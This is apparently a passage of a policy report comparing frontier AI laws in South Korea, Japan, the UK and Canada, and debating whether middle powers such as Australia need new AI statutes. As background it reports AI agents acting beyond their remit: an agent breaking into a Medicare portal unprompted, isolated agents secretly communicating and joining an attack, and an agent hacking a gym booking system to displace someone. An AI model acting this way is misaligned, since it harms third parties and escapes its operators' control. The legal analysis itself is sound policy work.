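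### South Korea: broad duties and small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which sets safety requirements for frontier AI, took effect on 22 January 2026, almost six months after similar duties began to apply in the EU. The Korea Herald called South Korea the first country to set such requirements, which is true only because the EU is not a country.

South Korea's safety duty applies only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also meet other criteria set by the Ministry of Science and ICT. Operators of these models may have to draw up a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life and report the results to the ministry, according to Cooley. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a more detailed draft notice, which would require developers to identify, assess and mitigate risks, manage incidents, and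 report to the ministry within set times. As written, these duties are close to what Australia now proposes.

The main doubt is whether the duty applies to anyone. In September 2025 The Asia Business Daily reported that no Korean or foreign model yet met the compute threshold, although the government expected some to do so. Developers have trained much larger models since then, and some of today's leading ones have very probably passed 10²⁶ operations. But companies seldom publish the figure, so the ministry would have to ask them or rely on outside estimates. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the threshold ensures very few models will ever meet it. That claim is too strong, since training runs keep growing. The article also complains that a company using a model need take no separate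 measures if the developer has met its own obligations. This matters more for ordinary AI products than for frontier risk, because only the developer can change the model.

The law applies to foreign companies whose systems affect users or markets in South Korea. Those without a local address must appoint a domestic representative if they meet any one of three thresholds, which ZwillGen lists as total annual revenue above 1 trillion won (about $670 million), revenue from AI services above 10 billion won, or at least a million daily users in South Korea. IAPP calls these thresholds exceptionally high. Google and OpenAI easily meet them, though most foreign start-ups don't, and a rule about frontier AI has little need to cover smaller companies. The representative gives the ministry a contact in the country for questions and orders.

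The fines are the weak part. FairNow's *What is the South Korea AI Basic Act?* gives the maximum as 30 million won, or about $20,000. For a company that only just meets the revenue test for a representative, that is

30 million ÷ 1 trillion = 0.003 per cent

of annual revenue. The European maximum of 3 per cent is a thousand times larger as a share.

Under the Korean law, a developer cannot be fined just for neglecting safety. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* explains that the minister can investigate, and that penalties apply for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative or disobeying an order to stop or correct a breach. A company with no risk management plan would therefore be fined only if the ministry found out and ordered it to write one, and the company refused.

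The ministry has not started fining anybody either. It announced a grace period of at least a year, so the first fines can come in January 2027 at the earliest. During the grace period, it intends to investigate only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. It would probably not investigate a break-in like the Medicare one, in which no patients' records were lost.

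The ministry says the Act is meant mainly to help the Korean AI industry grow, with some baseline safeguards. Large companies tend to obey direct orders from a government in whose market they want to stay, whatever the fine. The International Trade Administration advises American exporters to assess compliance before they launch in South Korea, which suggests that the US government expects them to take the law seriously. The Act may therefore be useful for getting documents from developers, but it is much less convincing as a deterrent.

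### Japan: an AI law without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act became law in June 2025. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), has 28 articles covering general principles, basic measures, a national plan and a coordinating headquarters, but no chapter on offences. The purpose clause describes AI as a fundamental technology for the development of Japan's economy and society, and most of the Act follows from that view.

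Under Japan's AI Act, companies have what Law.asia calls a "co-operation duty" to go along with government AI policy. The Act does not single out frontier models, set a compute threshold or require tests. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* points out that the article containing the duty also encourages companies to use more AI.

If a company does not cooperate, Article 16 lets the government give it guidance and advice, and publish its name where that seems necessary. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute says the government may also investigate and take countermeasures when AI infringes people's rights. It says many observers expect the government to rely on "naming and shaming".

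Publicly naming a developer can put some pressure on it. Australia had little more than publicity to use against OpenAI after the Medicare breach, and the company still apologised and promised to report sooner. A Japanese minister could name a foreign developer as easily as a domestic one. But naming only works once the government knows what happened, and the Japanese Act sets no deadline for developers to report incidents. Naming also loses force with repetition, because a company that has already been in the news for several breaches has less to lose from another, particularly if its customers have no better model to switch to.

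Under the Act, the government has mostly set up bodies and issued guidance. Besides the headquarters, it set up a council of around forty officials and a team of academic experts, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. In December 2025 it approved guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI, followed four days later by the first basic plan. TIMEWELL, a Japanese consulting firm, reports that the government wants its AI Safety Institute to grow towards 200 staff, which the firm describes as the size of Britain's institute.

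In March 2026 two Japanese ministries revised their AI guidelines for business to cover AI agents and AI that controls machines. TIMEWELL calls these "explicit regulatory targets", but the guidelines are voluntary. Japan has relied on voluntary guidance for some time. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) begins its list of policies with social principles from 2019. Even when both houses of parliament wanted stronger measures against deepfakes, they called for them in a non-binding resolution attached to the Act.

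Japan's approach would suit a country whose AI companies were mostly domestic and used to following informal guidance from ministries. But the companies that matter for frontier risk are in California, and Japan depends on their goodwill about as much as it did before it had an AI law.

### The United Kingdom: from a frontier AI bill to a cyber bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, and the new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July. Two years later Britain still had no such law. According to ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan told Reuters in August 2026 only that ministers would consider compulsory testing before release if regulation came to seem useful, and said he did not want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism".

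He also said that Britain's access to unreleased models was "really, really unique", shared only with the United States. This may help explain the hesitation, since a government that gets this much access by asking will worry that a law could make companies more cautious about helping. British access proved fragile a month later, though for other reasons.

By October the government was considering a different route, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on the 12th, Narayan (2026) said that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage their own risks, and that ministers were considering how the bill could deal with AI-enabled attacks and loss of control. They wanted to look at how organisations report near misses, how to reduce AI-driven risks that spread between organisations,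 and how to learn from incidents.

The other October measures did not need legislation. The government extended its cyber defence pilots, began planning how to respond if AI agents cause serious harm, and promised to explore how British hardware expertise could help verify developers' claims about their systems.

The bill updates rules that have applied to Britain's most critical services since 2018 and extends them to more technology suppliers. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that a regulated organisation would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The duty would cover significant breaches of a system's security even if the service kept running. Both the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre would get the reports. As introduced,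 the bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover for the worst breaches.

All of these reporting duties fall on the organisation that suffers the incident. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute raised this objection to the October plans, telling IT Pro that reporting might apply only to the "victims" and not to AI companies. If the Medicare break-in had happened to a British hospital, the 24-hour clock would have started when the hospital became aware of it. Services Australia's staff read OpenAI's email 84 days after the breach, so the British rule would have improved only the last few days of the response.

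On 19 October the UK government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI-related incidents occur and prevent repeats, and that consultation and secondary legislation are to follow.

Commentators disagree about how much power the new clause gives ministers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. On this reading, an American developer could come under the bill as a "critical supplier" if, for example, a British energy company used its model. Miller, who works for an AI security company, describes a much narrower power in *Cyber security*: the government could gather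 information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller reports that when an MP asked in the Commons for an example of an incident the clause would cover, the minister could not immediately give one and said he might have to reply in writing.

Smith seems to be describing the most that ministers could do with the clause and later regulations, and Miller its effect when it first comes into force. The bill covers a critical supplier only if a regulator designates it, after deciding that a failure of the supplier's systems could seriously disrupt an essential service. A developer whose model runs the controls of a power network might eventually qualify. But a developer whose agent enters a system from outside while researching something else is not a supplier, so the case that prompted much of the debate would still not be covered.

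Smith also warns that Britain could lose access to new models under rules of this kind. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law then, so something else must explain the 7 per cent. The extra four percentage points in the EU may be partly due to the AI Act, but they could also come from EU competition or privacy rules.

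Several members of the House of Lords wanted to go further than the government. UK Parliament's list of amendments includes a clause proposed by Lord Clement-Jones on standards, inspection and enforcement powers for the AI Security Institute. Lord Tarassenko also sought statutory powers for the institute. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* links his proposals to the Hugging Face hack in July. In that hack, around 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from each other reportedly found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack. Lord Birt wanted a single regulator, an Office for Cyber Resilience, because the bill leaves out much of the economy, but the government rejected the idea.

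It also rejected an amendment by Lord Clement-Jones for an emergency "kill switch", arguing that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking a model at home would not stop people misusing it elsewhere. That argument is good for foreign attackers but weaker for an agent that is going wrong inside a British hospital. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, by an executive at a software company, suggests a more practical remedy for that case: organisations should know exactly what each agent can reach and be able to cut off its access to one system at a time. Ministers have not ruled out blocking powers altogether. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported that in September they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security.

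The bill is close to becoming law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to return to it on 7 December. Burnham has also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants developers to be open about risks and "quick to report incidents". He is seeking this through an international agreement and by asking the companies. Britain's frontier AI bill could have made these legal duties, but it has not appeared.

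### Canada: a lapsed act and narrower bills

Canada came closer to a general AI statute than Britain did. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022 as part of Bill C-27, would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, and tell the government if serious harm was likely. The highest fines, for criminal offences, would have been C$25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue. In 2023 the minister proposed adding duties for general-purpose models. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025, and the government has not brought the Act back.

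The online harms bill of the time, C-63, also lapsed, but the government did revive that project. Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, counts Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, as the government's third attempt at such legislation. Ministers introduced it on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, the Government of Canada says that voluntary action by digital services has not kept pace with the scale and severity of online harms, which is a more candid judgement on voluntary standards than any in its AI strategy.

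The Canadian bill has attracted most attention for barring under-16s from social media accounts, but it also covers AI chatbot services. These would have to intervene when a user is in crisis and would not be allowed to pose as humans. According to DLA Piper (2026), a new Digital Safety Commission would have substantial investigative and enforcement powers. The bill sets penalties as a share of global revenue, so they would be significant even for a large foreign company. It would apply to services operating in Canada wherever their owners are based.

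Whether it would have changed anything at Tumbler Ridge depends on rules that haven't been written yet. The law firm BLG (2026) notes that most of the operational requirements will come in later regulations and guidance. Those regulations could count planning an attack as a crisis and require the company to call the police, or they could require only a message with a helpline number.

C-34 regulates conversations between chatbots and their users. It is poorly suited to an agent that breaks into a government website, because the agent can do so without chatting with any Canadian. The government's privacy bill would help only if the intruder took personal information, and even then it would apply mainly to the organisation that held the information. The certification proposed in *AI for All* is for AI products. It might help a hospital judge whether a product is fit to buy, but a model that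 a developer uses only for its own research is not for sale. Canada therefore has no statute or bill that would require a frontier developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities or report what its agents have done, even though Carney has signed two declarations calling for both.

### The statutes and bills compared

The table includes Singapore and India for comparison, as countries that rely on guidance. The British and Canadian rows describe bills that had not become law by early December 2026.

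| Country | Whom it covers | Main duties relevant to frontier AI | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Reach over foreign developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU members, including France and Germany | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra rules above 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission, test, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | European Commission, through the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; withdrawal of the model | Yes, if they offer a model in the EU |
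| South Korea | Operators of models above 10²⁶ operations that meet further criteria | Risk management plan, user protection, reports to the ministry | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000), with no fines before January 2027 | Yes, and large ones need a domestic representative |
| Japan | Businesses that develop or use AI | Cooperate with government policy | Government, under the prime minister's headquarters | None; the government can publish a company's name | By advice and publicity only |
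| United Kingdom (bill) | Essential services and their important technology suppliers | Report cyber incidents within 24 and 72 hours; give information after some AI incidents | Sector regulators and the Information Commissioner | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, as introduced | Only if a regulator designates them, or under later regulations |
| Canada (Bill C-34) | Social media and AI chatbot services | Intervene in crises; do not let chatbots pose as humans | Digital Safety Commission | A share of global revenue | Yes, for services operating in Canada |
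| Singapore | Nobody by law; organisations choose to take part | Voluntary testing with government tools such as AI Verify | None | None | None |
| India | Nobody by a dedicated AI law | Voluntary guidelines, alongside existing law | Existing regulators in their own fields | None specific to AI | Only through existing law |

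## Should a middle power write new law for frontier AI or rely on the law it has?

Both sides accept that ordinary law applies to AI companies, but they disagree about what a government should do while it does not know whether that law is enough. The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) treats AI-specific law as a last resort. Supporters of new law want duties that apply to frontier developers before anyone gets hurt, because otherwise a gap in the law might be discovered only through a disaster. The arguments below favour a short statute for frontier developers, together with repairs to general law, over a broad AI act or no new law. But the evidence is thinner than either side tends to admit, especially on costs.

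### The case for existing law

Supporters of relying on existing law hold that technology-neutral statutes already cover most of the harm. In 2024, Australia dealt with sexual deepfakes by making it a crime to share sexual images without consent, whether real or fake and whatever tool produced them. Sector reviews have also found few gaps. For example, TGA's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) concluded that the health laws it examined would probably need only minor and technical changes.

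These successes mostly concern people who use AI to do something the law already forbids. Australia's computer offences are also technology-neutral, but AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime* explains that they focus on "the intent and outcome of the conduct", and prosecutors cannot find intent when an AI agent breaks into a computer unprompted. The Productivity Commission recognises this kind of gap, listing harms that the law covers but for which AI makes liability hard to establish, perhaps because nobody can show how a model reached its decision.

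Amending the offence for all software, rather than just for AI, could work for break-ins. It would not work for a duty to let outsiders test a model, which has no obvious general version. The Commission's own example of justified technology-specific law is the design rules that cars must meet before anyone can import them into Australia. A frontier model is also a complicated import that its buyers cannot properly inspect, so the example supports the case for AI-specific law.

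The risk that AI statutes will quickly go out of date is a good reason to write duties in general terms, but a poor reason to have no duties. Legislators can spend two years on a definition that a new training method makes useless in a month. Courts can stretch general words to cover new facts, but they cannot stretch a number such as 10²⁶ operations. Relying on existing law does not avoid the problem, because that law also goes out of date. Australia's main computer offences date from 2001, when Parliament could safely assume that a person was behind every intrusion.

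A small country's size is a more serious problem, because a developer that dislikes its rules can leave. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* describes milder steps the developer can take first, such as raising prices, supplying a weaker model or giving other customers priority when computing power is short. The country cannot protect itself by stockpiling AI, as it could with oil. The Productivity Commission concludes that Australia should be a "regulation taker" and keep its rules consistent with international ones.

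Small countries have some room to legislate, because developers care about the additional cost of each new set of rules. If Australia asks for a safety framework and incident reports that a developer already prepares for the EU, complying costs little more than some legal work. The more Australia's rules differ from those elsewhere, the more likely the developer is to leave. Legislation can still be worthwhile, but this risk limits what a middle power can sensibly demand.

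The remaining worry is that the United States could retaliate through trade. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a digital services tax that would have fallen mainly on large American technology companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later. Leicht also notes that the US government is increasingly interested in using technology deals to win concessions in other areas.

A safety duty is a less attractive target for Washington than a tax, since it raises no money for a foreign treasury. Washington would also find it awkward to call outside audits discriminatory after asking the same companies for them in the White House Accord. The American government is not uniformly protective of the companies either. The Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers he opposed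 exempting AI labs from liability. Still, Trump has rejected global control of AI outright, and a company that loses an argument in Canberra can take it to Washington, so a government with large exports to the United States has reason to be careful.

### What the A$116 billion estimate measures

The most quoted argument against new law in Australia is that its costs would exceed the harm it prevents. Brookes reported in *PC wants stay on AI rules to unlock $116bn* that the Productivity Commission expected AI to add A$116 billion to the economy and had urged the government to resist new regulation to get the full benefit. The calculation does not support the headline's suggestion that the A$116 billion depends on the rules.

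The Commission multiplies the share of work tasks that AI could affect (20 per cent), the share of those tasks for which using AI would pay (70 per cent), and the average productivity gain on them (16.4 per cent):

0.20 × 0.70 × 0.164 ≈ 2.3 per cent

This is the gain in multifactor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Dividing by labour's share of income, 53 per cent, gives the gain in labour productivity, which the Commission then applies to Australia's GDP of A$2.67 trillion in 2023–24:

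2.3 per cent ÷ 0.53 ≈ 4.34 per cent

4.34 per cent × A$2.67 trillion ≈ A$116 billion

The Commission describes this as extra GDP "over the next decade", but the arithmetic implies a yearly amount of about A$4,400 a person once the gains have arrived, not a ten-year total.

None of these steps includes regulation, and the Commission states that it could not directly estimate the effect of AI reforms. The A$116 billion is therefore an estimate of what AI is worth, not of what new law would cost. EY (2026) separately estimated that AI would add A$95 billion to A$116 billion by 2036. The top of that range seems to match the Commission's figure by coincidence, and EY's estimate does not measure the effect of regulation either.

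The estimate is also very uncertain. Estimates of the multifactor productivity gain in the studies the Commission reviewed range from 0.5 to 13 per cent, and the bottom of that range would be worth only A$26 billion. The Commission chose 2.3 per cent as a cautious figure. Most of its evidence on individual tasks comes from models that are several generations old, so the true gain may well be larger.

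Regulation could change the economic gain from AI by changing the 70 per cent adoption rate that the Commission assumes. The Commission gets that figure by averaging two assumptions, that AI would be worth paying for in 50 per cent of suitable tasks if each firm built its own system and in 90 per cent if firms bought ready-made products. All else equal, each percentage point of adoption is worth about A$1.7 billion a year (A$116 billion ÷ 70). A law could easily cost that much by deterring a few firms from using AI, or gain as much by making nervous firms more confident, and the Commission writes that consistent regulation can promote trust and adoption. In CommBank's *AI, investment and regulatory reform key to lifting Australia’s flat productivity* (2026), the Commission's chair again put the labour productivity gain at about 4 per cent, with the outcome depending on how widely businesses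 adopt AI.

The Commission has better evidence of regulatory costs from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. It cites studies finding that technology venture investment in the EU fell by 24 per cent relative to the United States and the number of new apps fell by half. In one survey, firms with at least 5,000 employees spent an average of more than US$3 million on the transition. The Commission admits that most of this evidence is short-term and that firms may have adapted since.

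This is a strong warning against a broad AI act, which would also cover thousands of ordinary businesses. It matters much less for a statute covering perhaps a dozen developers, several of which already have similar duties in Europe. Australian companies also told the Commission that uncertainty was holding back investment. One of them, the accounting software company MYOB, asked what was happening to the proposed guardrails. Such uncertainty comes from leaving a proposal unresolved, so passing a clear law would end it just as well as dropping the proposal would.

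Nobody seems to have produced a comparable estimate of the harm that new duties would prevent. A rough calculation shows what one would need to find. Suppose a frontier law cost everyone A$200 million a year in total and the incident it was meant to prevent would cost A$50 billion (both figures are invented). The law would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of the incident by 0.4 percentage points:

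A$200 million ÷ A$50 billion = 0.004

Whether safety frameworks and outside tests achieve that is the question on which the cost argument turns, and productivity statistics cannot answer it.

### The case for new law

The best-supported reason for new law is that existing offences depend on human intention, which is why the Medicare incident was hard to prosecute. The lawyer Blaine Hattie says in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* that AI agents are a "poor fit" for the Australian offence of unauthorised access. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* reaches a similar view and adds that evidence held overseas would be hard to collect. Government sources thought OpenAI was unlikely to have broken Australian law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

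Some American lawyers think existing law can do more. Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor, told the Los Angeles Times that the Justice Department has statutes it can use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Another lawyer in the article, Jack Nelson, compared such a company to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. This argument gets stronger with each incident, because a company whose agents have already escaped can hardly call the next escape unforeseeable. But the FBI's director told Congress that his bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes, which would exclude every known case of a developer's own agents going astray.

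Using civil law can avoid the problem of proving intent. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And The Looming Problem Of Criminal Scienter* predicted in 2025 that prosecutors might turn to civil statutes, and American authorities have since begun to do so. The Indian Express's *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by an outside group. A non-profit sued the company under California's unfair competition law, and the Federal Trade Commission and California's attorney general are investigating. All of these actions rely on existing law, and the order Florida requested would apply before any further harm occurred.

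Middle powers cannot easily copy this, because a Florida court's order would apply to a company in its own country, whereas an Australian court would be trying to stop work in California. Australians can sue for serious invasions of privacy, but Sparke Helmore doubts that an individual could get evidence of what an AI company did. After the Medicare incident, there was no obvious victim with a loss to claim for. The premise about intention is therefore sound for criminal law but only partly sound for civil law, where the bigger difficulties are getting evidence and stopping work overseas.

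No general legal duty requires developers to report what their agents do or to open their models to testing. Governments can get this information without one, as Britain's AI Security Institute does, but few countries have as much to offer developers in return. A statutory right to test would help when a company is reluctant. It would not have helped Britain when the White House objected to its access, because Anthropic would have faced contradictory demands from two governments.

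Supporters of new law also argue that companies will break voluntary promises when keeping them becomes expensive. Compliance studies give this some support, since companies have done better at publishing documents than at showing that they protect their models. But Anthropic's six-week delay to its latest model was voluntary and presumably expensive. The real test is how a company responds to a bad result just before an important launch, but outsiders rarely see those decisions, so neither side has much evidence. Even a government that trusts most companies could still want a law because it worries about the least careful one.

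Penalties after a catastrophe come too late for the victims, but they can still work in advance if companies expect them. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that liability gives developers a financial reason to find risks and build protections before release. The trouble is that a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a precaution would reduce the yearly chance of a A$500 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and the developer is worth A$100 billion (again, the figures are invented):

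Yearly value to society: 0.001 × A$500 billion = A$500 million

Yearly value to the developer: 0.001 × A$100 billion = A$100 million

A precaution costing A$300 million a year would be well worth the money to society, but a developer that considered only its own liability would not pay for it. Compulsory insurance could bring the developer's incentive closer to society's interest if an insurer would sell enough cover. The threat of liability may be enough on its own for harms a company could afford to pay for, such as the theft of a database.

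Surveys support the claim that citizens want rules. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey report covering 47 countries, 77 per cent of Australian respondents said AI regulation was necessary, and only 30 per cent thought current laws and safeguards were enough to make AI use safe. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked what would make people more comfortable with AI. In their 2025 results, 72 per cent chose laws and regulations, up from 62 per cent two years earlier.

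These answers are weak evidence for any particular law. People may not know what current law covers, and they could agree that regulation is necessary without having to accept any drawback. Neither survey question distinguished the developers of frontier models from a bank that uses a chatbot. A more useful question would be whether people would accept a three-month delay to new AI products in exchange for independent safety tests. The surveys still show that a government proposing new duties starts with public support, which matters when companies threaten to leave.

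### An agent that causes harm nobody intended

Axios reports that an Australian asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. This incident is smaller than the Medicare one but legally harder, because a customer rather than its developer was running the agent.

If a customer's AI agent breaks into a gym's computer system and takes someone else's place in a class, existing law deals with some of the harm. The gym can give the place back, and it could sue if the intrusion damaged its system. A prosecutor would have trouble showing that the customer intended a break-in, unless the customer saw what the agent was doing and let it continue. The person who missed the class has lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

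The proposed failure-to-prevent offence would shift attention to the developer, but no sensible prosecutor would bring a case over one fitness class. A reporting duty would help only if the developer learned of the incident. Its main benefit would be that a regulator that received two hundred such reports about one model could see a recurring problem that no individual gym could, and act before the same behaviour affected hospital appointments. For unintended harm, then, existing law is reasonably good at remedying individual losses, while new law could help regulators detect patterns of harm.

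### An open-weight model from abroad

If someone in Brisbane downloads a Chinese open-weight model, removes its safeguards and uses it to steal a clinic's records, the criminal law works well. The thief intended the access, knew it was unauthorised and is within reach of the Australian police.

A frontier statute would add little. The developer may have no Australian office or revenue, so the regulator would struggle to collect a fine, and nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Australia could put duties on local companies that host or distribute the model, but the thief could get it elsewhere. McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* reports AI companies' own warning that open-source models make responsibility harder to assign.

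In another version of the example, a legitimate Brisbane company runs the model as an agent, and the agent breaks into the clinic by accident. A rule for developers would again miss the party that could have prevented the harm. A general duty on whoever operates an agent would cover the company, wherever the model came from. Open-weight models are therefore the best argument for repairing general law, even in a country that also passes a frontier statute. They are also a reason to spend money on the clinic's defences, since some attackers will be beyond the reach of both the general law and the statute.

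### A developer that delays release in one country

Companies have repeatedly released AI products late in Europe, or not at all.

| Product | Where it came late | Delay | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Bard chatbot | EU | About two months, to July 2023 | Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information |
| Meta's AI assistant | EU | About eleven months after its wide American launch, to March 2025 | Ireland's privacy regulator had asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' posts |
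| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | EU | About five months, to March 2025 | Competition rules about opening Apple's systems to rivals |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | EU and UK | Just under three months, to February 2025 | OpenAI named no particular law |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that can read images | EU | Licence excluded EU users from September 2024 | "Unpredictable" European regulation |

All of these delays began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. When companies or regulators cited a law, it was a privacy or competition law, which is the kind of technology-neutral law that opponents of AI statutes prefer. Britain, which had no AI act, waited as long as the EU for Sora. Relying on existing law therefore does not protect a country from delays.

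The examples also show that companies can use a delay as a bargaining tool. Apple and Meta had commercial reasons to blame European rules that they wanted to change, so their explanations deserve some scepticism. A comparison of delayed and withheld releases by the Centre for the Governance of AI is better evidence than any company's statement, though it does not isolate the effect of safety duties.

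How much a delay matters depends on the product. A two-month wait for a video generator is a nuisance, but Leicht argues that weaker AI could seriously handicap defence against cyber attacks, because attackers will use stolen models, jailbreaks and near-frontier open models whatever the defender's government decides. A country that delays a model by two months will probably still get it before open models catch up, but not before a thief or a skilled jailbreaker has used it. A frontier law could reduce this problem by letting security agencies and operators of critical systems use a model during its review.

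Delay also exposes a weakness in rules that apply only to companies operating in a country. If a developer stayed out of Australia to avoid such rules, Australians would lose access to its product, but the developer's AI agents could still reach Australian websites. Duties to report and prevent harm should therefore depend on where the harm happens, even though they would be harder to enforce against a company that doesn't operate there.

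### Positions between the extremes

The smallest change would be to amend criminal and cyber law. Australia's rapid review supports considering this, and *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) argues for it directly. Such an amendment would deal with the problem of intention and need not mention any particular model. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that the threat of prosecution has not prevented much in cyber security so far. The threat has done little to stop criminals who hide their identities abroad, but it should affect AI developers more because they have offices, shareholders and well-known executives.

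LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* proposes filling the same gap by giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. LawAI wants developers to design agents that refuse to act illegally, but the law places duties only on persons, so LawAI says that telling an agent to follow the law is a bit like telling a cow to. Legal duties would have helped with the Medicare agent if OpenAI had managed to train it to obey them, but that is a technical problem that legislation cannot solve.

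Liability reform would make developers pay for harm without requiring a conviction. California has taken a modest step with AB 316. According to Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, it stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, although they can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would go much further and apply the strict liability that American courts use for blasting with dynamite, so that companies would pay for damage however careful they had been. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, argues in Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation* (2026) that making software companies responsible for every harmful error would "kill off software development".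 He prefers a safe harbour that protects them from liability if they take certain basic precautions.

The choice between Porcaro's and Knake's proposals depends on whether anyone knows which precautions are adequate. Experts can name many of them for ordinary software but mostly cannot yet for frontier agents, so a safe harbour might protect companies that follow a checklist even if their models escape. The LessWrong essay *We should push for no-fault liability* adds a good argument against relying on negligence in the meantime. A company that looks for risks may create evidence that it knew about them, so it has a reason not to look. Strict liability removes that reason, at least for the question of fault.

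For middle powers, liability has a practical advantage over fines. California's courts can generally enforce a foreign court's award of compensation, but the state's law on recognising foreign judgments excludes fines and penalties. An Australian victim might therefore be able to collect compensation from a developer in California even if an Australian regulator could not collect a fine. The victim would still need to show a measurable loss and prove who caused it.

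A narrow frontier statute requires a few developers to test and secure their models and to meet reporting duties. Australia's government now supports one, and OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted the reporting duties. The opposition Coalition welcomed the proposed safeguards but wants them to promote innovation, according to Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. Such a statute provides information that criminal law and liability do not. It does little about open-weight models or careless operators, and it needs a regulator that understands the technology.

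Supporters of a broad AI act want rules for uses as well as models. The Australian research centre ADM+S told the Productivity Commission that existing laws are extremely difficult to apply to complex and opaque AI systems, and need an overarching act to work. Sophia Duan of La Trobe University told IDM that trustworthy AI needs more than voluntary guidance. The Commission replies that mandatory guardrails would duplicate rules in fields such as medical devices and regulate companies' processes without directly preventing harm. Its argument about duplication is persuasive. Its preference for regulating outcomes suits problems such as discrimination or faulty products, which happen often enough for a regulator to learn from them, but is a poor fit for rare catastrophes because the regulator would act only after the harm was done.

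The Human Technology Institute suggested a fast review of priority gaps in existing law alongside work on the guardrails. The Commission objected that officials would then be designing the guardrails without the review's results. That objection is reasonable for an economy-wide act, but much weaker for a duty on frontier developers to report incidents, because the gap there is already plain and the duty would overlap with little else.

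Australia or Canada could recognise another jurisdiction's rules, so that a developer could satisfy an Australian or Canadian duty by showing that it meets, for example, the EU's code of practice. The Productivity Commission's "regulation taker" position is close to this, although the Commission opposes a broad act like the EU's. Australia's parliamentary committee has also accepted the principle of recognising evaluations by other countries' institutes. The Commission's survey in December 2025 found no international consensus that Australia could join. Countries and American states with broad AI laws accounted for about 35 per cent of the OECD's GDP, and those with no AI legislation in force accounted for 49 per cent.

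Even without a consensus, a government can recognise one set of rules, and the EU's is the obvious candidate because the main developers have signed its code. However, an incident report sent to the EU may never reach the Australian or Canadian government. Recognition should therefore cover safety frameworks and tests, while each country keeps its own requirement to be notified of incidents that affect it. For a small market, a narrow statute of this kind, together with changes to criminal law and liability for operators as well as developers, gives most of the benefit of new law with the least risk that developers will withhold products.

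### Evidence that would settle the factual disputes

Most of the premises on both sides are factual, and the laws now in force should produce some of the missing evidence.

| Premise | Evidence that would help to decide it |
| --- | --- |
| Existing law already reaches the harms | A decided case about an agent's unprompted break-in; completed reviews of gaps in criminal and civil law |
| New duties cost more than they prevent | Developers' spending on the EU's duties since August 2025, and serious problems that the duties brought to light |
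| Statutes age faster than models | How often the EU and South Korea have to rewrite their duties, not only their thresholds |
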